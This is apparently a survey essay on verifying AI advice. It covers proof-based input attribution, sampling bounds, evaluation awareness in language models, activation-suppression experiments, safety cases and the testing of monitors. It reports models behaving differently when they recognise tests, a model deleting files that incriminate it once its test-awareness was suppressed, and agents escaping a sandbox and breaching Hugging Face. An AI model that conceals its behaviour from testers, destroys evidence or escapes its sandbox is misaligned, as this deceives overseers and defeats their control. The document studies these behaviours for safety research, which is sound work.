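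On one traffic-sign network with only a few thousand weights, FAME took 7.4 seconds and kept 322 inputs on average, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and kept 338. FAME doesn't guarantee a minimal set, and on another of the four test networks it kept more inputs than VeriX+ (333 compared with 313). Boumazouza and colleagues also produced formal explanations for ResNet-2B, a compact network with a more modern design, and believe they are the first to do so.

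Methods that only sample alternatives are faster, but their sets usually aren't sufficient. Bassan and colleagues used a solver to check sets from two such methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each dataset. At best, 25% of the sets were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 at most 3% were.

### Hard in the worst case

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete* for networks made of ReLU units. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But no known method quickly finds one in every network that has one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. To prove a set sufficient, a solver must prove that no counterexample exists, which is just as hard in the worst case. Finding a minimal set takes about one such proof attempt per input.

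Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, a program has to search through the possible sets and, for each one, check all the alternatives that might show it is insufficient. Finding the smallest circuit that matches a model on every input involves the same kind of two-level search. Bassan and colleagues cite an analysis of circuit discovery by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham among the results showing that provable explanations take a lot of computation.

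These results make it very unlikely that any program is both exact and fast on every network, but a particular network can still be easy to analyse. The bridge rule takes at most eight runs, and Bassan and colleagues could settle most inputs on heavily merged networks. Success on small networks doesn't show that a language model would be easy to analyse. A tester can give the solver a time limit and keep any input it fails to settle. The set may be larger than necessary, but it is still sufficient.

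### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues for a similar limit on certifying whole AI systems. A procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. According to Agarwal, no procedure can have all three properties when alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. Any two are possible:

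| Properties | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers | Can take exponential time |
| Sound and tractable | Range calculations | Certify only part of the input range |
| Complete and tractable | Scores on safety tests | Can pass a misaligned system |

The argument rests on two barriers. One is computational and follows from the NP-completeness result. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always answer it correctly. Agarwal notes that this stronger result doesn't apply to deployed language models because they have a fixed context length and finite precision.

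The other barrier is about evidence. Imagine a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A tester can distinguish an aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 from a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 only by trying an input between those values. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide somewhere between 0 and 1.

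Agarwal's proof assumes that a procedure learns about a system only by querying it, so it is convincing for a tester who can only run the system. It doesn't establish the barrier for a developer with the weights, who could read the threshold and use range calculations to cover infinitely many inputs without trying each one.

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to keep its output above a limit throughout a square region. Range calculations certified up to 49% of the region but were inconclusive for 64% or more. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below the limit somewhere, in which case it was correct not to certify the whole region.

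The trilemma is less of an obstacle for a verifier with one file and one conclusion. The alternatives to consider may be finite, and a sound procedure is useful even if it sometimes fails to find a proof.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Suppose the bridge file contained 20 yes-or-no records and the verifier wanted to prove that C alone is enough. Without understanding the model, they might have to run it on all 524,288 combinations of the other 19 records. If they could show from the weights that a clear inspection report always outweighs the other 19, a short argument would cover every combination.

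Such an argument would be a compact proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* compares compact proofs with brute force, which means running a model on every example in a dataset and recording the results. Brute force gives the model's exact performance but takes the most computation. A correct account of the model's mechanism should allow a shorter proof with a useful guarantee, while a vague account leads to a looser guarantee. For a given strength of guarantee, proof length therefore measures how well people understand the model.

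Researchers first did this by hand for toy transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models. In later work on networks trained to do operations from group theory, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length. Writing a new proof for each model and task doesn't scale, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a general recipe that uses a crosscoder's features. It limits the error layer by layer:

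error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer

K is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10, even with no new errors. Real errors may partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case. So far, the recipe gives informative guarantees only for single MLP layers. They also cover only average performance on a dataset, so a verifier would need a different proof for one file.

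### When there is only sampling

A verifier who can't get a proof can hold some records fixed, replace the others at random and run the model many times. If the advice would change in a fraction p of such cases, the chance of seeing no change in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 runs without a failure, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

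Testing on small samples can be very misleading. Wu and colleagues tested sets of pixels produced by Anchors by overlaying the rest of each picture with other pictures. Of 100 sets for digits, 85 passed with 10 overlays, but only 37 passed with 1,000. Ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Suppose the tester checks whether B alone is sufficient by making A and C bad independently, each with probability 0.1. The advice changes only when both are bad, which happens in 1% of runs. There is a 37% chance that 100 runs show no change, and the tester would then put the failure rate below 3%. That is correct for the sampled files, but if A and C come from the same gauge and always fail together, the real rate is 10%.

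Random replacements, like random masks, work worst when triggers are rare. If they produce a trigger once in a million runs, a test of 3,000 runs has a 99.7% chance of missing it.

### True inputs and the physical world

A solver's proof that C is sufficient would still be valid if the inspector had missed a crack, but the bridge might be unsafe. The proof also takes the model's weights as given, so if the assistant learned a false fatigue rate in training, that rate would affect its advice in every case the proof covers. A customer who uses the assistant over the internet also can't easily confirm that the model answering them is the one in the proof.

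Critics raise similar objections to proposals for mathematically guaranteed AI safety. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the description of the world it starts from. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This could rule out certain faults in the code, but it couldn't guarantee the landing, which also depended on the hardware and on conditions on Mars. The critics expect proofs about harm to people to be much harder. They say that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on entire human bodies over years.

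One reply accepts some of this criticism of the boldest claims but points out that other proposals were narrower, including a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make specified pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Neither requires simulating the human body. The synthesiser's guarantee would still depend on a good list of pathogens and on a machine built exactly as the proof describes, and people would have to check both.

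The claim that C is sufficient is narrow in the same way, because it concerns only how the assistant's output depends on its input. If solvers could handle a network of that size, one could prove the claim without any model of steel or traffic. Someone would still have to inspect the bridge to find out whether the report is true.

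## A worked case: what tells a model that it is being tested

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations and record what it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working for a company gets a chance to delete files that reveal its own misconduct. If it leaves the files alone in 100 such scenarios, the developer can conclude that it would do the same in real work only if the tests match real work in every input that affects the behaviour. A sign that the scenario is staged may be one of those inputs, and real work doesn't contain it.

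A model's ability to recognise a test is called *evaluation awareness*, and it already limits what testers can conclude. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was in a test.

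Like the bridge verifier, the tester needs to know which cues in a scenario the behaviour depends on, and whether those cues are coupled.

### Regressing a stated belief on labelled cues

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from a 2025 training programme for AI safety researchers, looked for the cues as follows:

1. The researchers collected 198 scenarios from published benchmarks, their own chats and coding sessions. Three of them rated how real each one looked.
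2. They showed the scenarios to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked in 162 different wordings whether each was a test, and averaged the answers.
3. They read the answers about the least real-looking scenarios and listed the features that the models mentioned.
4. Another model scored every scenario from 0 to 1 on each feature.
5. They used LASSO to fit a weighted sum of the features to the models' average answers, and repeated the fit on resampled data to see which features kept their place.

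The ratings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the human ratings at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent sessions. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typos suggested a real user. In agent sessions, placeholder file names and simplified tools suggested a test, and a user who changed the requirements halfway through suggested real work. Requests that raised ethical questions looked like tests in both settings.

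Like other weighted sums, this one can't show coupling. Adding terms for combinations of features would have been hard with so little data, since even 20 features form 190 pairs, almost one for every scenario. When two features usually occur together, LASSO may also keep one and drop the other, and resampling only partly corrects this.

A label can also track something other than what it names. A formal system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) made chats look like tests but made agent sessions look real. The researchers suspected that their own data was the cause, because they had generated "real" agent sessions with a coding tool called Aider, and the formality score happened to pick those sessions out.

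A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a comment on the report, a reader described trying two of the wordings on Anthropic's internal coding traffic. With one, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 prompts real on all three attempts. With the other, many more real prompts were called tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that wordings that work well for one family of models don't carry over to another. Using a fixed set of wordings lowered measured awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real interaction. A larger study of 1,000 transcripts had reported AUROC scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions.

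The bigger limitation for a tester is that the regression only explains how a model answers questions about a scenario. A cue could affect those answers without affecting whether the model deletes the files.

### One notice, three clauses

*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) measured behaviour directly across 32,170 responses in three phases. It is an individual's draft report and has not been peer-reviewed, although the author filed the plan for the clause experiment before running it.

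In the first phase, giving eight models a notice that they were being evaluated did not clearly change how often they refused requests overall. For the five closed models together, the change was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +2.3.

The next phase used prompts from a dataset that labels each one as a test or as ordinary use. Six models refused the test prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. But the labels weren't assigned at random, and the test prompts may contain more harmful requests, so the difference doesn't show that the models recognised a test.

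The last phase, with 4,970 responses, split the notice into its three claims: that this is an evaluation, that safety researchers will review the response, and that someone will compare it with behaviour in deployment. Each model answered each of its prompts five times, with a neutral system prompt, with each claim alone, and with the full notice. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B had 297 prompts each, and four other models had 100 each. An online summary by the author gives about 18,000 responses for this phase, but the smaller number fits the design.

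The full notice had a clear effect on only two models, in opposite directions. The table gives changes in the refusal rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Full notice | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.0) | +5.4 (+1.4 to +9.4) |
| Sum of the three clauses tested alone | −7.7 | +5.1 |
| Full notice minus the sum | +1.0 (−4.7 to +7.1) | +0.3 (−6.7 to +7.4) |

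No single clause had a significant effect on any model after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a researcher runs many tests at once. Jonnalagadda calls the result "additive-compatible" and says it doesn't prove that the clauses' effects add together.

### Coupling or low power

The individual clauses may show no effect because they work in combination, or because each one's effect is too small to detect with 297 prompts.

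Suppose each clause accounts for a third of the effect on Qwen3, or 1.8 points. The interval for the full notice implies a typical random error of about 2 points, which is larger than that. Qwen3's clauses belonged to a group of 12 tests, so the strongest result needed a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to count as statistically significant. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) If the single-clause estimates are as noisy as the full-notice estimate, a real 1.8-point effect would pass that threshold about 2% of the time. The equivalent figure for Opus is about 5%.

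The effect of the full notice on Qwen3 had a p-value of 0.013, so it would have failed the same test. The test could easily have missed a clause that produced the entire effect by itself, so finding no significant clause is almost no evidence of coupling.

The last row of the table is more informative. If the clauses worked only in combination (pure synergy), their separate effects would sum to zero, and the difference would equal the full effect. That would be +5.4 for Qwen3, well inside the interval, and −6.7 for Opus, outside it. The Opus data therefore count against pure synergy, though synergy could still account for more than half of the effect. Pure redundancy, where any one clause alone has the full effect, would make the difference about +13 for Opus and −11 for Qwen3, which fits neither model's data.

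Even this comparison has a flaw, because the neutral prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and all the other conditions left that sentence out. Any effect of leaving it out counts once in the full notice's effect but three times in the sum, which could hide an interaction or create the appearance of one.

### Eight conditions instead of five

A *factorial* experiment tests every combination. Three clauses, each present or absent, give eight conditions, and Jonnalagadda ran five of them. The missing three are the pairs. To see why they matter, suppose the full notice changes refusals by 6 points:

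| How the clauses combine | One clause | Two clauses | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up equally | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Any one is enough | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It takes any two | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| It takes all three | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last two rows look the same without the middle column. Even a result of 2 points for each clause and 6 for all three doesn't prove that the effects are additive, because synergy and redundancy can cancel each other out.

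*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) studies how sellers' cues influence AI shopping assistants, but its design could be adapted here. It gave each of three cues a fixed slot in the product description and put a neutral sentence in any empty slot, so all eight versions had the same number of sentences. The effect of the neutral sentences then cancels out of the interaction formulas. The experiment detected no interaction. With only six pairs of products, however, the interval for the interaction between one pair of cues ran from −2.6 to +7.9 points, and the paper doesn't claim that the effects are exactly additive.

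For the evaluation notice, a tester would

1. write a neutral sentence of similar length to replace each clause, and keep the rest of the system prompt the same throughout;
2. run every prompt under all eight conditions;
3. apply the four-run interaction test to each pair of clauses, once with the third clause absent and once with it present;
4. decide beforehand how small an interaction has to be to ignore, and call the clauses additive only if the whole interval is below that size.

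The last step keeps a noisy experiment from being mistaken for evidence of no coupling. But precision takes many responses. With noise like Qwen3's, about 6,000 responses per model would give an 80% chance of detecting an average clause effect of 1.8 points at the 5% significance level. An interaction of the same size between two clauses needs about 24,000, because it is a difference between two differences. A three-way interaction needs about 96,000, three times as many as in Jonnalagadda's whole study.

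The same design would work for the cues from the regression. A tester could write eight versions of one scenario, covering every combination of having or lacking multiple-choice options, placeholder names and an ethical dilemma. This would show whether the cues change behaviour and separate the effects of cues that normally occur together.

### Suppressing the internal signal

Jonnalagadda knows of no earlier study that splits such a notice into clauses. The closest work from a laboratory, in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, examines the model's activations. Researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers made the other four from pairs of opposite prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario"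 from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the activations away from each direction at every token and repeated the safety tests.

| Test | Responses that normally mention a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
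| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the staged temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing ten random features by the same amount had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misaligned actions. This control was needed because a large enough change in any direction might have made the model behave badly.

The 9% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 takes misaligned actions in deployment, because it comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to make the effects visible. Anthropic also can't rule out that some directions mix awareness with ethics, so that suppressing such a direction weakens both. Even with suppression, the model behaved no worse on these prompts than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions about 11% of the time.

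The card reports the effect of one direction at a time, so, like leave-one-out, the experiment could miss directions that back each other up.

The researchers also examined 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the model gave without interference, setting aside those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of four of the features predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Awareness of being tested seems to be one influence among several. It also need not involve strategy. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

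Results for later models are similar. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic as finding "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour after suppression. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Awareness that leaves no trace in the text

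In one of the staged temptations, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction linked to testing, it deleted them. This suggests that the model had recognised the test without mentioning it. But this is only one example, and with the direction suppressed, the model wrote no reasoning about deleting the files. That is unusual and may mean that the intervention had damaged its reasoning.

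The same suspicion led Anthropic to withhold the full results of one set of tests from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The model had often written that it recognised the test scenarios, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

Heidari and colleagues measured both kinds of awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness.

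The probe's score also barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. The models may often detect tests without mentioning them. But benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in format and subject, and the probe may detect those differences rather than a representation of being tested. Pushing activations along the probe's direction made the models mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection with what they write.

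In Jonnalagadda's first phase, the notice lowered Opus's refusal rate by 34 points and raised Qwen3's by 22 on harmful requests where the reasoning never mentioned a test, whether or not the notice was present. However, the Opus figure comes from 65 prompts chosen based on the model's own responses. On a broader set of 125 harmful requests, the average change for Opus was zero.

Editing the reasoning text doesn't settle the matter either. According to Jonnagaladda's survey of related work, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed sentences about being tested in the reasoning of eight open models and found little effect on the answers. Schoen and colleagues did find an effect, but on a different outcome, how often models took covert actions. A tester can't assume that a mention of the test affects what a model does, or that a model that doesn't mention the test hasn't noticed it.

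### Larger models and scattered cues

The cues may change as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters gave format or artificial-looking details as the reason more than 90% of the time. For the largest, with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and most of the other explanations involved recalling a known benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

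Those explanations may not be faithful, so Singh and Chaudhary also applied Integrated Gradients to two sizes of the Phi-3 model. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. A short list of suspicious words would therefore cover less of what the larger model responds to. It is unknown whether the trend continues in frontier models, which are far bigger.

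They then tried to make the models classify 200 test prompts as real use. On average, rewriting the prompts worked 48% of the time, suppressing an internal direction worked 27% of the time, and doing both worked 70.5% of the time. Suppression alone worked on 39% to 41% of prompts in the larger Gemma and Phi models but on at most 23.5% in the smaller ones, which suggests that the larger models represent the distinction more cleanly.

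### Cues nobody thought to label

A regression can give weight only to features that somebody has labelled. In the study of 198 scenarios, the researchers found the features by reading the models' explanations, so they would have missed any cue that the models used but never mentioned. They also fitted the weights on the same scenarios they had used to find the features, which makes the list look more complete than it may be.

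One way to detect unlabelled cues is to remove all the labelled ones together and see whether the model can still distinguish tests from real use. Singh and Chaudhary came close to this by using an editing program to replace words that pointed to a test with words that pointed to real use. The models still classified about half of the prompts as tests, so either the program missed some of the labelled cues or the models were responding to others.

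Testers can use the internal methods without first listing possible cues. Anthropic noticed the "Fake or suspicious content" feature because it became more active on misalignment tests as training went on. But the feature's label doesn't identify the words in the prompt that activate it. To find them, a tester would have to trace the feature back to the prompt, change the passages that activate it and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

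## Deciding what to verify when the list may be incomplete

A tester looking for the cues behind a model's behaviour and a verifier checking advice on a bridge both end up with a list, and neither can show that nothing is missing from it. The case against relying on such a list has four premises:

1. Verification through inputs needs a list that omits no critical input.
2. If inputs are coupled, separate checks do not add up.
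3. The list and the couplings can come only from understanding the computation or from trying every combination of inputs.
4. Neither is available for frontier models.

If all four premises are true, verification through inputs leaves a gap of unknown size. But each premise has exceptions, and a verifier can sometimes arrange the work so that an exception applies.

### Checking everything, or admitting less

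The first premise fails when the verifier can check the whole file. If there are ten short records, an engineer can confirm all of them without knowing which ones the assistant used. The engineer could also rely on a proof that checking some smaller set is sufficient, but nobody can produce one for a large language model.

If the file is long, the verifier can instead choose a few records, check them, and give the assistant only those. If the assistant still advises reopening, its new advice is based only on checked records. The original advice may have had a different basis, but the verifier no longer needs that advice.

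This leaves the risk that an excluded document contains a reason to keep the bridge closed. Someone therefore has to read the rest of the file for objections. That is less work than verifying all of it, because an excluded document that supports reopening can't mislead the assistant.

Restricting the file also doesn't stop the model from using facts it learned in training. Supplying a checked fatigue rate may override the learned one, but the verifier can do this only for facts they think of.

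An agent that can search the web needs a barrier against unchecked pages as well as a short file. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models in computer clusters without live internet access. The company does this to contain the models, but it would also keep unchecked pages out.

### What coupling does to a check

The second premise confuses checking whether a record is true with checking whether the advice depends on it. Checking each record's truth separately is enough, because if the strain reading (A), the calibration record (B) and the inspection report (C) are all true, no coupling among them can make the advice rest on a false record. Testing dependence on each record separately is not enough, because the advice may depend on a combination of them, which is why removing the bridge records one at a time gave three zeros.

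Coupling is a problem mainly because it keeps records off the list. It also matters when the checks are unreliable; for example, an engineer who checks both A and C against the same faulty gauge will pass both.

### Assumptions in place of understanding

The third premise leaves out the option of assuming that the model's behaviour is simple in some way. For example, SPEX relies on sparsity, and the fast estimates of single removals in very long prompts rely on stability.

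The best reply is that someone has to test the assumption, and the test may have the same weakness as the search. For example, a surrogate can predict the effects of random removals almost perfectly and still miss a rare combination. The verifier can rely on the assumption only for the kinds of combination the test would have detected.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It represents any observer by the groups of situations the observer can't tell apart. The observer must give the same verdict on every situation in a group, since it has no basis for giving different ones. So behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but they can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. A probe of the model's internals has a similar limit if it can't tell apart two states that the model keeps separate.

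Suppose a tester replaces the valid calibration record with an expired one. If the advice changes, the assistant distinguishes the two records. If it stays the same, the assistant may have missed the difference, or it may have detected it and answered as though it hadn't.

That second possibility matters most for a model that conceals what it can do. A verifier who trusts the assistant not to conceal anything can interpret an unchanged answer more simply. But removing records is also a test, and a model that can recognise tests may detect this one from a page missing in the file.

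Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how finely the verifier divides the file. Nobody can try every combination of 1,000 sentences. But if the sentences come in ten documents, there are only 1,024 combinations of documents, and a program can run them all. The results include every backup and joint effect among whole documents, which are often what people check anyway.

Adding one plausible false version of each document gives three states per document and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Testing them all is possible but takes a lot of compute, and a model whose answers vary would need several runs of each combination. With twenty documents, even the simpler two-state test takes more than a million runs. The premise therefore holds for long files, and also for remembered facts, which can't be removed by editing a file.

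### Checking the answer instead of the route

This argument matters less if the verifier can check the answer directly. Suppose a model labels a maze solvable and highlights a path. Anyone can confirm this by following the path with a finger, even if the model reached its answer another way.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use this example to argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they help people check the answer. They list 29 results from experiments in which an AI advised a person, and note whether the two together did better than either alone. They did in all five results where the explanation let people check the answer. In the other 24, the explanation mostly highlighted words or scored the importance of features. Twenty-one of those showed no such gain. The remaining three showed one, but it also appeared when people saw only the AI's recommendation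 and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they had access to the published results when they did. The successes also came from tasks such as mazes and trivia, where answers are unusually easy to check, and this may partly explain them.

Fok and Weld accept that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to check. Even in the maze, checking a proposed path can prove that there is a way through, but not that there is none. Advice to reopen a bridge is closer to proving that there is no way through, because it depends on there being no serious damage anywhere.

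The verifier can ask the assistant for a load calculation that gives the source of every figure, instead of advice. An engineer could then redo the arithmetic and look up each figure, including the fatigue rate. If the calculation is right, it supports reopening the bridge regardless of which records influenced the assistant.

But the calculation may leave out a danger, such as erosion around the foundations. One proposal is to have a second AI system look for such omissions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how people might use debates between AI systems to judge work they couldn't easily assess alone, and sets out the assumptions this relies on and the research still needed. A debate between two copies of the same model might do little to reveal a danger that both overlook.

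In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) apply the same preference for checking to whole deployments. They argue that regulators shouldn't base permission to use an AI system mainly on an explanation of its internals. To license surgeons, society relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence, rather than on a theory of their cognition.

Their alternative, *calibrated verification*, has six requirements for each specific use: a defined domain, outputs that others can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each gets a score v of 1 if it is in place and 0 if it isn't, and the overall result is the lowest score:

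coverage = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A system with excellent test results and no monitoring therefore gets 0. Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which detecting a hazard in a model's internal representations was not enough to correct the model's output. The study, by Basu and colleagues, found a gap of 53 percentage points between detection and correction.

Their case is persuasive for deciding whether to use an assistant at all, but it is less useful to someone who doubts a particular piece of advice they already have. A clean record on 300 similar bridges would suggest a failure rate below about 1%, but it couldn't reveal that this bridge's inspector missed a crack. Monitoring also depends on mistakes coming to light, and a bridge may stand for years after bad advice. Institutions often skip monitoring, too. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of the documents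 for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

### Safety cases

A developer has to combine all these kinds of evidence when deciding whether to release a system. One way is to write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic judged that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. It proposed instead a clear argument that others can check and that ideally sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

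*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for a system's safety into four types. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system behaves well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Its examples for both control and good behaviour include interpretability.

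Arguments from good behaviour can miss what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, inputs rare enough to escape testing but common enough to turn up in use. A safety case can list every input the testers found critical and still fail on one of these. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability. Those based on monitoring, written reasoning and testbeds ranked highest overall, but none of the sixteen got full marks on all three criteria. Experiments with planted hints are a reason to rate written reasoning lower, because models often did not mention the hints that influenced their answers.

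In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

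The fullest account of the internal checks is in Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers use targeted ablation or resampling to find out how training produced the misbehaviour. So the proposal does use attribution, but to explain a failure that has already happened.

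Interpretability also works as an alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that probes on the model's activations form the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, and other models then review its reasoning and use of tools. An alarm can miss some cases and still be useful because another layer may catch them, whereas a claim that no critical input is missing is false if even one is missing.

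A safety case also depends on a complete list of the ways a system could cause harm. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that the proposal includes an item called "residual risk completeness" and worries about the proposal's tendency to enumerate risks. OpenAI's experience supports that worry. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures, which lengthened the list but did not show that it was complete.

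### Planting records of known importance

A verifier who can't prove that a list is complete can measure how often the method behind it misses things. One way is to plant records whose importance they already know:

1. Write a record that should change the advice, and insert it into a copy of the file.
2. Run the assistant with and without the record to confirm that it does.
3. Apply the attribution method and see whether the record appears on its list.
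4. Repeat with different records in fresh copies of the file.

If the method finds 45 of 50 planted records, its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. Even if it finds all 50, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

The plants have to include coupled records. To plant a backup, the tester inserts the decisive fact in two places and confirms that the advice changes only when both are removed. Suppose 25 of the 50 plants are single records and 25 are backups. Leave-one-out would find all the single records and none of the backups. The tester should report the miss rates separately, as 0% for single records and 100% for backups, because the 50% average would hide this difference.

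Planted records can also be easier to spot than real ones. In Young's experiment, models mentioned some kinds of hint much more often than others, so a miss rate measured on one kind of record may not apply to another. Planted records are most useful when they match the style, length and position of the records the verifier is worried about.

Developers already do something similar with monitors. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. In one replay, it ran its expanded system on records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging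 Face.

That is only one case, and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to that same incident, so their success on it is unsurprising. A better sign came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither case gives a miss rate. Measuring one would require many known incidents, including some the monitors' designers had not seen.

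### Estimating what two methods both missed

Two methods can also be used to check each other. Biologists use this idea to count fish, in a technique called *capture-recapture*. They catch 40 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back, then later catch 30 fish. If 24 of the 30 have tags, the first catch apparently included 80% of the fish, so the lake holds about 40 / 0.8 = 50.

Suppose one method finds 40 critical inputs in a large bridge file, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The same calculation gives

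estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different inputs, so both methods missed an estimated 4. The second list serves the same purpose as the planted records, which is to measure what share of known critical inputs the first method finds.

The numbers are small, so chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. The usual formula gives a typical error of about 2.7 inputs, and these lists are compatible with anywhere from zero to about nine missed inputs.

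The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the methods miss things independently. Suppose both work by removing one record at a time, and the file has 70 critical inputs, 20 of which are backups that neither method can detect. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 inputs with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 50. The methods would have missed 24 inputs instead of the estimated 4, and we couldn't detect the error from the lists.

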